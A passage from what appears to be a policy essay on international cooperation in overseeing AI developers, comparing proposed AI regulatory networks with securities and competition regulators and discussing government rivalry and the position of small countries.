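But a large developer can afford years of litigation, and its own government may listen when it complains about foreign regulators. The banks in Verdier's example used similar influence to loosen their rules. The advantage of having few targets also disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because authorities again have to look for many small users, some of them anonymous.

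Agreement about what is wrong may matter even more. Governments almost everywhere condemn fraud, but they disagree about training on personal data, what a chatbot may say and how much testing a developer must do. Even within Canada, privacy authorities disagreed about whether OpenAI had resolved the complaint about ChatGPT. IOSCO's rule bars regulators from refusing to help because the conduct is legal in their own country. A similar rule for AI would require a government to help penalise its own company for something it permits. Securities regulators accept this, but the laws they enforce are fairly similar, and IOSCO's screening made them more so.

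An AI network could start with conduct that every member condemns, such as lying to a regulator about test results or hiding a serious incident. Both resemble the deception that consumer authorities already pursue. Members could later add more contested rules, as they learn how their partners use the evidence they share.

Rivalry between governments is the hardest difference to overcome. A government may expect a strategic advantage from letting its AI developers move faster than foreign competitors, whereas no government expects one from protecting a lottery scam. It may also suspect that a request to examine a model is an attempt to copy it. The SEC's failure to get Chinese audit papers shows that a signed memorandum may not help when governments disagree about something important to them.

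Rival governments can work together against criminals, as they did in INTERPOL's First Light operation, which China funded and the United States and Russia joined. The same governments might agree to warn one another about AI-enabled fraud or a stolen model. They would have much more reason to hesitate before letting foreign inspectors into their leading companies.

For the most dangerous models, rivalry therefore strengthens the case for an international body and makes governments less likely to create one. A testing network or a direct line between officials would be a poor substitute, but officials could at least use it to pass on a warning. Political leaders would then have to decide what to do, as the G20 leaders did in the financial crisis.

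### Countries with small agencies

Small countries would benefit greatly from sharing the work, but they have little market power or expertise to offer in return. Kastlová notes that large developed countries are arguably less willing to sign competition agreements with small or developing ones. An AI oversight system built from bilateral agreements would probably leave many countries out.

An entrance test could also exclude countries whose regulators lack the required legal powers, even though their residents use the same chatbots. IOSCO reduced this problem by helping members prepare legislation and keeping a list of those that had promised to seek the missing powers. An AI network could do the same and separate warnings from confidential files. Any government could receive a warning that a chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, while only regulators that had passed the test could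 see the underlying conversations.

Small countries could also save time by copying the laws of a larger partner, a process Raustiala observed among securities regulators. But a law designed for the EU might require more inspectors than a small country could hire. Slaughter points out that officials who learn a foreign model can still depart from it for their own reasons. A small country might, for instance, rely on another country's safety tests but check for itself how a chatbot performs in the local language.

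Larger countries have a selfish reason to help smaller ones. Verdier found that cooperation in securities was much harder with offshore financial centres, some of which attracted business through lax and secretive regulation. A small country could attract AI companies in the same way, by offering cheap electricity for data centres and asking few questions about their use. Paying for a few inspectors there might be cheaper for its neighbours than dealing with the consequences.
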